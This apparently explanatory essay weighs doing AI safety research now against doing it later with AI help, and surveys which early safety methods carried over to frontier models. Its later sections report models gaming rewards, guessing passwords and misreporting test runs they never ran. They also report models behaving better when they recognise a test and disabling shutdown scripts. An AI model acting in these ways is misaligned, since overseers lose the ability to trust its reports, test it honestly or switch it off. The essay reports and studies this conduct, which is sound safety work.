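# Whether to do AI safety research early or later with AI assistance

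## The choice between safety work now and safety work later

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it deals with models already in use, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities or training them not to deceive their users. Much of it concerns far more capable systems, which people might fail to control. Because those systems do not exist yet, anyone who wants to make them safe has to decide when to do the work as well as what work to do. They can start now, or save effort for the period just before such systems arrive, when there will be better models to study and AI can do much of the research.

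A researcher planning her work for 2027 might have an idea for an interpretability method, a way to use a neural network's internal activity to work out what the network is computing. She could spend the year writing the code and running the experiments mostly herself. Or she could spend a couple of months specifying exactly what the method should achieve and building a test that tells good results from bad ones, then leave the rest to AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own). In 2028 or 2029, the agents may finish the same project in a fraction of the time. Waiting would free most of 2027 for other work, but she would be betting that the agents will be good enough and that 2029 will not be too late.

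### A deadline that nobody knows

"Too late" here means after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord is more specific. He means AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend). He picks this threshold because plans that would produce results afterwards are likely to be badly disrupted. The reason is stronger for safety research, because a method for controlling powerful systems is of little use to people who have already lost control of one. Ord told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that transformative AI is "the deadline for alignment", alignment being the branch of safety research that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers want.

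Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. Ord's median estimate is 2038, and his 80% range is from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five, and he told Wiblin that he could not rule out nine months. He expects the uncertainty to last until arrival is close, so waiting for a clearer date would leave time only for hurried responses.

A researcher could regret either choice, depending on when transformative AI arrives. If it comes in 2028, the project she left for 2029 never happens. If it comes in 2050 and she did the project without AI help in 2027, she spent a year on work that later tools could have done in weeks.

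### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about whether to delay safety work tend to treat three questions as one: when a given piece of work is worth most, which kinds of work suit which period, and who or what does the work.

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports hearing now and then that most present safety work is marginal because most of the relevant work will happen at crunch time. Crunch time is the short period just before transformative AI, when the systems that matter exist and AI does much of the research. Most of the work may well happen then, but it doesn't follow that early work is worth little. Surveying the ground takes very little of the labour in constructing a building, but it still has to be done first.

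It is uncertain how long crunch time would last. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that the default might be about twelve months between the automation of AI research and AI that nobody can control. She thought this period had to last at least six months or a year for people to use AI for safety work. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, there would be no time to use it. Even in her hopeful view, crunch time would only make many tasks easier to automate, and she was firm that people shouldn't put off all work until then.

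Answering the question about kinds of work requires distinguishing direct work from the work that supports it. Direct work is research aimed at the safety problem itself, such as the interpretability method. Supporting work improves or enlarges later research, and includes training new researchers, raising money, and comparing research plans to see which deserves more people. The best times for direct and supporting work can be quite different, so "work early" and "work late" may both be good advice for different people.

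In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) uses "direct alignment work" more narrowly, to mean making particular AI systems more aligned. He treats running experiments and doing conceptual research on what alignment should mean and how to measure it as separate types, though all three count as direct work in the broad sense. He separates them because they differ in what it takes to automate them and in how much damage a subtly misaligned AI researcher could do.

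Whether people or AI do the work depends only partly on the date. Cotra said in the same interview that friends of hers in safety research were already getting big speedups from AI, while AI was much worse at her own work of writing, thinking through odd questions and deciding on grants. People may also still be needed later. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, the forum writer frmsaul (2026) proposes giving AI the tasks whose results anyone can check with a number, and notes that people would still have to decide which numbers are worth raising. So the researcher could use agents for half her project in 2027 and might still have to do part of it herself in 2029.

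### What one more year of work adds

Marginal value is what one more unit of work adds, given all the other work that gets done. It usually falls as work accumulates, because people tend to do the most useful work first. Economists call this diminishing returns.

Suppose the *n*th person-year of work on a problem is worth 12/*n* points, so the first is worth 12, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. People have already put in three person-years. If the researcher worked on the problem in 2027, that would be the fourth and would add 3 points.

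Now suppose that AI agents will do 100 person-years of work on the same problem in 2029. The total is then 103 person-years without her work in 2027 and 104 with it. Because the order of the work doesn't matter, her year adds 12/104, or about 0.12 points, which is one twenty-sixth of what it seemed to add.

That collapse assumes that the agents' work can replace hers and that it arrives before the deadline. If it has only an even chance of arriving in time, her year is worth 3 points half the time and 0.12 the other half, or about 1.6 on average. Losing about half the value matters, but it doesn't settle the choice, because her next-best project for 2027 might be worth less than 1.6 points.

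In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that few people work on AI safety now compared with later, and that this scarcity raises the value of direct work done now. In the example, this is true if transformative AI arrives before the later researchers do, or if her result changes what they go on to do. If they would have redone her project in time, the scarcity of researchers in 2027 adds almost nothing to the value of her work.

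How much safety research can be done later depends on the research multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 3, a twelve-month project takes four months, and at 10 it takes about five weeks. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* includes a passage in which the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt imagined one year at a multiplier of 3 followed by one year at 10. In theory, those two years would produce as much research as 13 years without AI help. He called the scenario quite optimistic and supposed that half the benefit might be lost to delays in putting the AI to use, the burden of safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work in particular. That left about six additional years of progress.

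A single multiplier hides differences between tasks. Cotra's experience suggests that in 2025 the multiplier was much higher for machine-learning experiments than for grant decisions. Using a multiplier also assumes that AI scales up human work, but *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* raises the possibility that AI might just add to it. If AI multiplies human work, a skilled and well-prepared person is more valuable at crunch time than today, and preparing people now is doubly valuable. If AI adds a large amount of its own research, human work done at crunch time becomes a small share of the total.

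### From decades of human labour to a few years of AI labour

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work to reduce existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He relied on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Their median estimate of the year by which there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, while the median for a subgroup of top AI researchers was 2050. Ord concluded that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away.

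With that much time available, he thought direct work would mostly be better done later, because people understand distant threats poorly. He thought the next decade should go mainly to building up the field and working out its direction. Some early research might still be needed to learn whether the risk was credible, or to earn enough academic respect to attract many more researchers, but he valued such research for its effect on later work. By "later" he meant decades of human labour by people with better information and tools, and the essay does not consider AI systems that do the research themselves.

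The forecast date has moved little in twelve years. The survey's 2040 was for human-level AI and Ord's 2038 is for transformative AI, so the two are close but not strictly comparable. The time remaining has roughly halved simply because time has passed. In 2014, Ord recommended a decade of building and steering, with more direct work in the decades after that. The first decade ended in 2024, so his advice already implied a change of emphasis around now. Others expect less time. According to Wiblin, Cotra in late 2025 expected AI that beats the best human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s.

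The larger change is that AI could do more of the late work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks how long a person would need for the tasks that AI completes about half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis from early 2026, found that this length was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024, though it forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. At the faster rate, a researcher who waits one year can hand over tasks ten times as long. Research on AI itself has also sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

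AI agents already do some safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a model. The agents worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, for which public tests exist. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Somebody may have to build a similar test for the interpretability project before agents can work on it in the same way.

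Postponing a project in 2014 meant leaving it to a successor, perhaps one still at school, whereas a researcher planning her work for 2027 could leave a project to software that she will run herself two years later. Her wait would be shorter, but its benefit would depend much more on whether AI can do the work.

### The considerations on each side

Several considerations favour leaving direct work until later:

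- People see distant threats poorly, so early work may go to the wrong problem.
- Today's models may be poor stand-ins for the systems that will matter.
- AI help will make many projects faster and cheaper.
- Other people, or AI agents, may do the same work anyway.

Others favour doing it, or preparing for it, sooner:

- Transformative AI may come early, and as *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, only people at work now can act on near-term risks.
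- Some research steps have to follow one another, and extra workers cannot shorten the time they take.
- Early work can set the direction of later effort.
- It can also increase the number of later researchers, or their skill and resources.
- Late researchers will know more but will work under severe time pressure, according to *"Endgame safety" for AGI* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work).
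- New AI tools take time to fit into real projects, so people need some practice with them beforehand.
- AI systems may turn out to be bad at the safety work that matters most, or may undermine it if they are misaligned.
- AI companies may put nearly all their AI labour into making AI more capable, which Cotra told 80,000 Hours was the likeliest way for the plan to fail.

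## Why work done early may miss the problem

Ord claimed in 2014 that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help against it. He calls this problem nearsightedness, and it is one reason to leave direct work until later. Someone who works when the threat is close can fit her effort to what she sees, so an hour of work is worth more the later it comes, other things being equal.

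This argument only works if researchers come to understand the problem better before the threat arrives. If transformative AI comes suddenly, or if nobody recognises it until afterwards, waiting will not give them time to work with better information.

The argument that early work may miss the problem also depends on people being able to do more about a problem when they see it better, which *"Endgame safety" for AGI* disputes. A late researcher could have a prototype that reliably deceives people and still not know how to fix it. She might think she had fixed it when she had only made it better at avoiding detection. Or she might discover that the whole design was wrong, with no time left to start again.

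Ord didn't think other things were equal, so he recommended a decade of building the field and setting its direction. Research results are much harder to redirect than general-purpose resources such as money and political influence. Ord thought nearsightedness does little damage to those resources, because their owners can decide how to use them once the threat is clearer.

### How an early project loses its value

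Ord imagined someone who considers AI the largest existential risk and spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. Her decade could turn out to be partly wasted in several ways:

- She worked on the wrong risk, because something other than AI was more dangerous.
- She worked on the wrong part of the right risk. Perhaps self-improvement wasn't the critical part of AI, or policy to regulate AI research would have helped more than technical work.
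- Other people would have done the work anyway, as part of mainstream AI research.
- Later tools would have made the work much easier.

Ord criticized her for leaving herself more exposed to bad luck than she needed to be, but he didn't blame her for failing to foresee any of this.

If a researcher working early chooses the wrong risk, or the wrong part of the right one, her results may never be useful. Even if they are useful, other people or better tools might have produced them anyway, or could have done so with little effort.

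Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He based this on his judgement of how easily the work could go wrong in the ways above, not on a calculation, and at the time he thought most of the risk from AI was still decades away.

Moderate assumptions give a result near his figure. If an early project has a 50% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of addressing the right part of it, and a 50% chance that nobody else would have done it, its chance of making a difference is one in eight. If a later researcher has an 80% chance on each count, her overall chance is about 51%. If better tools also let her do twice as much in a year, a year of early work is worth about 12% of a year of her work. Slightly more pessimistic guesses would put it below 10%.

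Ord's estimate seems to need adjusting for AI safety in 2026. Part of his discount came from the chance that AI was the wrong risk to work on, which matters for someone choosing among all existential risks but much less for someone deciding when to do AI safety research. Without that factor, the early year in the example is worth about 20% of the later one. But the discount for later tools may have grown. If AI lets the later researcher do ten times as much in a year, instead of twice as much, the early year falls to about 4%. So the case for waiting now depends less on poor foresight than it did in 2014, and more on how much AI will speed up the particular project.

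Uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to work early, since only people working now can address a risk that arrives soon. Cotton-Barratt (2015) made this reply to Ord in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, adding that people have a better idea of what will be useful if AI comes soon. He asked people how many times as relevant present work was to AI arriving within 20 years as to AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, and got five answers, ranging from 0.5 to 3. This comparison differs from Ord's, but none of the answers was close to tenfold.

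### A second tenfold estimate

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, gave an estimate similar to Ord's in an exchange about whether safety researchers should avoid speeding up AI. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, had criticised his view that some work that speeds up AI does little harm. Christiano replied that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, when time is worth more. He thought most of the safety community's work was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to catastrophe, though he said the average gap might be smaller.

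Even if most present projects are worth only a tenth as much as a late project, the average can be higher. If nine out of ten are worth a tenth as much and the remaining one is worth as much as a late project, the average present project is worth 0.19 of a late one, or about a fifth. Someone who can tell which project is the exception has little reason to wait.

Christiano's estimate, like Ord's, was not a measurement. He based it on his view that safety research becomes far more useful as the danger approaches, and that people invest more in safety when the risks are immediate. He allowed that people might eventually conclude that really good safety work began only once they had systems in which to study the risks.

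### Experiments on stand-ins for dangerous models

Some safety researchers go further and argue that most of the work that counts can't start until dangerous models exist. They don't conclude that present experiments are a waste of time. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The systems that matter are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if people deploy them carelessly. Until such systems exist, researchers have to experiment on weak proxies, present-day systems that stand in poorly for the future ones.
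2. About 90% of the real work will happen in early crunch time, after a company has trained its first such model and before it starts using the model internally.
3. Safety researchers' hours will be extremely scarce in that period. Delay might cost the company a billion dollars of revenue a day, as well as its position in a race with competitors. The company may also have far fewer safety researchers than the whole field has today.
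4. It is therefore worth spending months now to save days, or even hours, in early crunch time.
5. Experiments on weak proxies can save some of that time, so they are worth running even though they aren't very informative.

Early research could save time later in several ways. Suppose that one technique catches 80% of the lies that researchers have trained a present-day model to tell, and another catches 60%. Nobody should expect those percentages to hold for a dangerous model, but the ranking might, and then a team with only a few days would know which technique to try first. The team could also reuse the software from the earlier experiment. And the field would know who is good at what, such as finding ways around a company's safeguards or studying a model's internals.

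People who hold this view would start from a problem they expect in early crunch time. They would reason about it, pick out something they are unsure of, and build a present-day experiment that broadly resembles it, taking only rough, qualitative lessons from the result. Once a dangerous model exists, researchers can test the model itself along with the company's actual plan for using it, and see whether a team of mock attackers can cause a catastrophe. The exact numbers matter then, because the test uses the real model and the real plan.

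The view also applies to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. The best argument that a weak model is safe is often that it can't do much harm. Perfecting that argument teaches researchers little about how to show that a powerful model is safe.

Step 4 is the most demanding. Suppose a researcher could spend three months, about 65 working days, on either a practice experiment or direct work worth a tenth as much per day as work in early crunch time. The direct work would be worth 6.5 crunch-time days, so the experiment has to save more than 6.5 days to be the better choice. If it saves only two days, it is better only if a crunch-time day is worth more than about 32 of her present days. Spending months to save hours would require an even larger ratio. Ord's tenfold estimate isn't enough to justify such trades, so they depend on researchers' time becoming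 extraordinarily scarce.

Proxies also improve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports that newer models show hints of safety-relevant behaviour that earlier models didn't, such as scheming and recognising tests. Researchers have also become better at deliberately training such behaviour into a model, so that they know what there is to find. The team thinks it is usually best to wait for more capable models when the best available proxies are still extremely limited. This rule is more selective than putting off all experiments until crunch time, because there may already be a good proxy for studying test recognition but none for some other behaviour.

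### When a bad experiment does harm

One reply to the weak-proxy argument is that people learn too much from bad experiments. Researchers may go into crunch time with confident, wrong ideas about what is going on, which could make them slower than if they had known nothing or cause them to miss a fatal problem. An ideal reasoner would give a poor experiment very little weight, so seeing its result could never leave her worse off on average.

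Defenders of the argument accept that this happens. They think experienced researchers mostly know how to discount the numbers, whereas newcomers take the results too literally and mistake senior researchers' warnings for ordinary modesty. Critics think experienced researchers make the mistake too, because their experiments often don't even roughly measure what they are supposed to. If so, there was never a good reason to think the results would carry over to dangerous systems, and the right response is to ignore them completely.

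The objection is strongest against using weak proxies to rank techniques. Suppose that a crunch-time team has two techniques to choose from, only one of which works, and that trying the wrong one first wastes a week. Without any earlier experiment, the team would pick the right one half the time. A proxy that points to the right one 60% of the time saves the team a tenth of a week on average, while one that is right 40% of the time wastes the same amount. The team loses more time if confidence in the ranking keeps it working on the wrong technique for a month. The objection is weaker against using proxies for practice, because the software still works and the researchers still have their experience even if the experimental result was worthless.

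Researchers can also fit a method too closely to the proxy. The DeepMind team's example is a lie detector that catches a model only when it explicitly admits that it is about to lie. The detector could do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss real strategic deception. The team recommends regularly asking how a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal, and changing the proxy when that happens.

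Other researchers doubt that present work is so much less valuable, and some think that particularly good research now can be worth as much as the same amount of work at crunch time. This is compatible with Christiano's estimate, which covered most work and allowed for exceptions. But it means that researchers shouldn't apply a tenfold discount to every project without considering what the project is.

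### A crunch time with no clear beginning

The weak-proxy argument assumes that a company trains a dangerous model, pauses to work on safety, and then starts using it. But a company might instead keep changing parts of a system made of several models and tools. The system could become dangerous without anyone having just trained a new model, and people might not notice until much later. A researcher waiting for crunch time could therefore miss its start. She might also be wrong to dismiss her current experiments as practice, since some of the systems she is studying could already be the ones that matter. In 2023, *"Endgame safety" for AGI* raised the possibility that crunch time had already started, though its author doubted it.

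*The Checklist* (2024), written by the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic, also says that the period in which AI does much of the research will probably begin gradually and ambiguously, though it might end abruptly. It predicts that most of the work people have to do will fall in the preparation period that comes first, which seems to contradict the 90% figure.

Part of the disagreement is about when preparation ends and crunch time begins, so the two sides could classify the same work differently. Anthropic uses "AI Safety Levels" to grade the precautions its models need. Level 4 roughly covers models that can act with near-human autonomy or that people could plausibly misuse to cause a catastrophe. *The Checklist* counts the early stages of level 4 as possibly still preparation. People who make the weak-proxy argument think early crunch time begins as soon as a company has trained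 its first level-4 model.

*The Checklist*, by contrast, recommends building tests for the next level of danger early, even though they will seem premature, because getting a test right takes many attempts. On this view, much of the necessary work is on methods that people can start improving before they have the model they will eventually test.

### A model's quirk and a general theorem

It helps to compare two results that look like opposites, a finding about one particular model and a theorem about every possible learner.

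As the DeepMind team describes it, the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly dropped to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that was linked to recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

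The 0% and 8% figures come from one model on one set of tests, so researchers will learn little from them about a model built several years later. The warning that a perfect score may mean only that the model recognised the test is likely to stay relevant much longer. Subtracting the pattern might work on later models, but researchers would have to check each time that it had revealed the model's ordinary behaviour and not caused new behaviour. Anthropic also needed the result to audit the model before release, so the work was useful straight away, whatever its later value.

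One simple no-free-lunch theorem concerns a learner that sees some inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and has to guess the label of an input it hasn't seen. If every possible way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, the learner will be right exactly half the time, whatever method it uses. This is because every labelling has a counterpart that differs only on the unseen input. The learner gets the same training examples in both cases, so it makes the same guess, which is right in one case and wrong in the other.

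The theorem will hold for a future superhuman system just as it does for a program from the 1990s. It also has some bearing on safety, because it means that examples of good behaviour can't guarantee good behaviour in a new situation unless one assumes something about how the situations are related. But real situations are related, which is why machine learning works at all. A developer needs to know how her particular system will extend what it learned to new situations, and she can't work that out from the theorem.

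A theorem can hold for every learner and still address the wrong part of the problem. Other people might have proved it anyway, or AI might later find the proof in an afternoon. Some researchers think theory deserves at least as much suspicion as experiments on weak proxies, because it is further removed from the systems that matter. The Sonnet 4.5 finding is much narrower, but Anthropic learned from it that its tests had stopped working.

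## Which safety methods from older systems reached frontier models

If people see distant threats as poorly as Ord thought, much early safety research should be of little use on later systems. About a decade of research is now available to check this. Around 2016, safety researchers were testing their methods on image classifiers, simulated robots and programs that learned to play video games. The frontier models of 2026, the most capable at the time, are large language models, which companies train first to predict text and then to hold conversations and carry out tasks. These models are not yet transformative AI, so the check can only show whether safety methods have carried over this far.

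The early methods fall into three grades, according to how far they carried over:

- In use: developers apply the method to frontier models, perhaps with changes of detail.
- Replaced: the idea behind the method is still current, but developers pursue it by other means.
- Little use found: public accounts of frontier models give little or no sign of the method, though a company might use it privately.

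These grades measure adoption only. A method can be in use and still work badly.

### Learning from human preferences

Preference learning is the clearest case of an early method that is now in use. It builds on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. Video games come with a score, but nobody can write down a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare examples of behaviour instead. Their method has four steps, which run side by side:

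1. The system tries things out, and the software picks pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to score behaviour in a way that predicts the person's choices. If clip A scores 2 in total and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person will choose A is *e*²/(*e*² + *e*), or about 73%.
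4. The system trains to earn a high score from the reward model. This changes its behaviour and supplies new clips.

People spent at most five hours on each task and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. That was enough for it to learn most of the Atari games and simulated-robot tasks without seeing the real score. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to reward with a formula.

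Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took about five years to produce a useful language model. Christiano (2023) recounts this history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. In mid-2017, he and a colleague tried the method on an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, but the results didn't look promising enough to pursue on a larger scale. A bigger team at OpenAI finished its first project with language models in 2019, and InstructGPT followed in 2022. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

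Training still uses human comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on how it trained and tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives crowd workers. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary for the next version, which came out in November. But people no longer supply all the feedback. Much of the reinforcement learning now uses coding and computer tasks, which another AI model or an ordinary program can grade.

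Reinforcement learning from human feedback still worked after a complete change of architecture because it requires little. Someone has to be able to judge which of two outputs is better, and the system has to be able to learn from a score. Both conditions hold for a language model writing essays, as they did for a simulated robot learning to do backflips. The method is also easier to apply to language models, since a model that has already learned to write only has to learn which kind of writing people want.

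### Reading a network's internal activity

Interpretability researchers kept the same aim but changed their methods several times. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They found neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels, and traced the connections the network uses to combine them into a car detector. They called such a group of connected neurons a circuit.

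Tracing circuits neuron by neuron is difficult, especially in language models, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore turned to dictionary learning, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts the activity of a larger one into a long list of "features", only a few of which are active at a time, and is trained to rebuild the original activity from that list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. In 2023, Anthropic used the method to break down 512 neurons in a very small language model into more than 4,000 features. A year later, it extracted up to 34 million features from its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

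So hand-traced circuits in image models count as replaced, while dictionary learning is in use. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was the company's first to include tests based on this kind of interpretability, including the experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's features for recognising a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models with those features suppressed. By April 2026, Anthropic was using features to search the records of a training run. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes software that flagged transcripts in which a feature was unusually active, including episodes of manipulation and of getting around security.

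Sparse autoencoders were adopted despite some discouraging results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared them with linear probes for detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that were not in the detectors' training data. Linear probes, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2016 for image classifiers, take a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. The probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar tricks. A detector that used a single sparse autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training examples, and one that used about 20 could fit them but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar tricks. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for jobs such as finding faults in a dataset.

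Sparse autoencoders may not be needed even for spotting faulty data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simple methods were about as good at it, and that adding sparse autoencoders to a collection of simpler detectors brought no consistent improvement. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In many settings, the sparse autoencoders got similar interpretability scores whether the transformer had been trained or had random parameters. The fact that a feature looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

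These results count most against using sparse autoencoders to detect something that researchers can already label, but auditors often don't know what to look for. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, suppressing the features also changed the model's behaviour, so Anthropic wasn't relying only on how meaningful the features looked.

A newer method may in turn replace dictionary learning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes two networks that are trained to make an accurate reconstruction of a model's internal activity. The first turns a snapshot of the activity into a written explanation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that explanation alone. Anthropic used this method on an early version of Mythos 5.1. In one session, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a game and reported how its test runs had gone, although it couldn't run anything. The explanation of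 its activity at that point included "never actually ran it in the session". Such explanations can be wrong, because training rewards them for helping the reconstruction, not for being true.

Reading a model's internals better doesn't always help a developer decide what to do. According to the November system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools found internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model recognised a test and that this affected a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) complained that the card gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction.

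### Debate and other help for human judges

Preference learning fails if people can't tell which output is better. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a person who knows less than either decides who won. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

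"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that received only six pixels of each image. It identified the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were picked at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters took turns revealing pixels to support rival answers.

Researchers could not test debate on real arguments until language models improved. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, an estimate that was too low by about two orders of magnitude.

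Debate has had encouraging results on larger models under favourable conditions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges got 88% right after a debate, against 60% without one. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks. It clearly helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. The results were mixed when the debaters were merely more capable than the judge, which is closer to the situation Irving and his co-authors designed debate for.

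Debate counts as replaced. Its main idea, that AI should help people judge AI, is now ordinary practice, but the help usually comes from a single model with no opponent. For example, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 check training episodes for cheating and Claude Mythos 5 score the roughly 4,100 sessions of its behavioural audit. A single judge takes less compute and is probably good enough while people can still check a sample of its verdicts. Debate was meant for systems whose work people can't check, so its poor grade in 2026 may only mean that it was early, and it could still come into use later.

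### Cheating at games and at work

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the letter of a goal but not its intention. When a system does this to earn reward, researchers usually call it reward hacking. The best-known early example comes from a boat-racing game that OpenAI described in 2016. The program earned points by hitting targets along the course, and it found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20% higher than human players without finishing the race.

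A system trained on a reward learned from people can still find behaviour that the reward model overrates. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined comparisons with examples of human play on nine games. Their system played better than any human on two of them, but in some cases it exploited mistakes in the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had already found that collecting comparisons throughout training partly fixed this, because people could mark down new exploits as they appeared.

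The same failure occurs in current agents. *Reward Hacking*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes a test in which the model had to make training code run faster. The model moved the computation into a function outside the timed section, which raised the score without making the code faster.

Throughout training, Anthropic now measures how often its models cheat. On a large group of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for the earlier Claude models Anthropic tested. Attempts to cheat were much more common. On tasks given to both Mythos 5.1 and recent models, a classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model.

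Results were worse on tasks that involve using a computer's graphical interface. Some showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and so rewarded it for guessing one. The habit carried over to a later test with login screens, where all the Claude models tried to guess credentials every time. Anthropic reviewed its computer-use tasks and found that about half either rewarded cheating or left an easy opening for it. It had checked new tasks for such openings, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find them.

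Early work on specification gaming described a failure that has persisted through every change of architecture, and it gave people a reason to look for it. New methods have mostly replaced the early ways of detecting it. People could see for themselves that a boat was going in circles, but Anthropic depends on an AI classifier to screen training episodes. The early remedy of watching for new tricks during training is still in use, and it is how Anthropic caught the password-guessing.

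### Gridworlds, off-switches and broken vases

Other researchers built toy worlds to study safety problems one at a time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, presented eight, each a small grid of squares on which a program moves. The program receives a reward, while a separate score, hidden from the program, measures how well it does what the researchers want. Two standard learning programs did poorly on the hidden scores.

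One of these worlds has a supervisor who punishes the program for taking a forbidden shortcut but is sometimes absent. A program that only maximizes reward will avoid the shortcut when the supervisor is there and take it when he isn't. Claude Fable 5.2 behaved similarly in a November 2026 experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that invited cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

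The gridworld posed the right problem nine years early, but developers can't use it to estimate how often Fable 5.2 will cheat. As tests, gridworlds are among the methods that have been replaced. Anthropic's audit uses about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. In some, the model works on a real computer that is cut off from the outside world.

Safe interruptibility has fared worse. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied it in 2016, using the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, somebody switches it off. These interruptions reduce the reward from fetching boxes, so the robot may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods avoid this. One of them, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action as though the best possible action will follow it, so an interruption that forces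 the robot to do something worse doesn't lower the estimate.

Public accounts of frontier models show little use of this result, which was meant for a different kind of learner. It concerns what a system learns from past interruptions, but a language model that has never been interrupted can read about an off-switch in its instructions and work out that being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task. The early work was still right to worry about systems resisting shutdown. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* covers 2025 tests in which several frontier models resisted shutdown in order to complete tasks, and some disabled the shutdown script 89% of the time.

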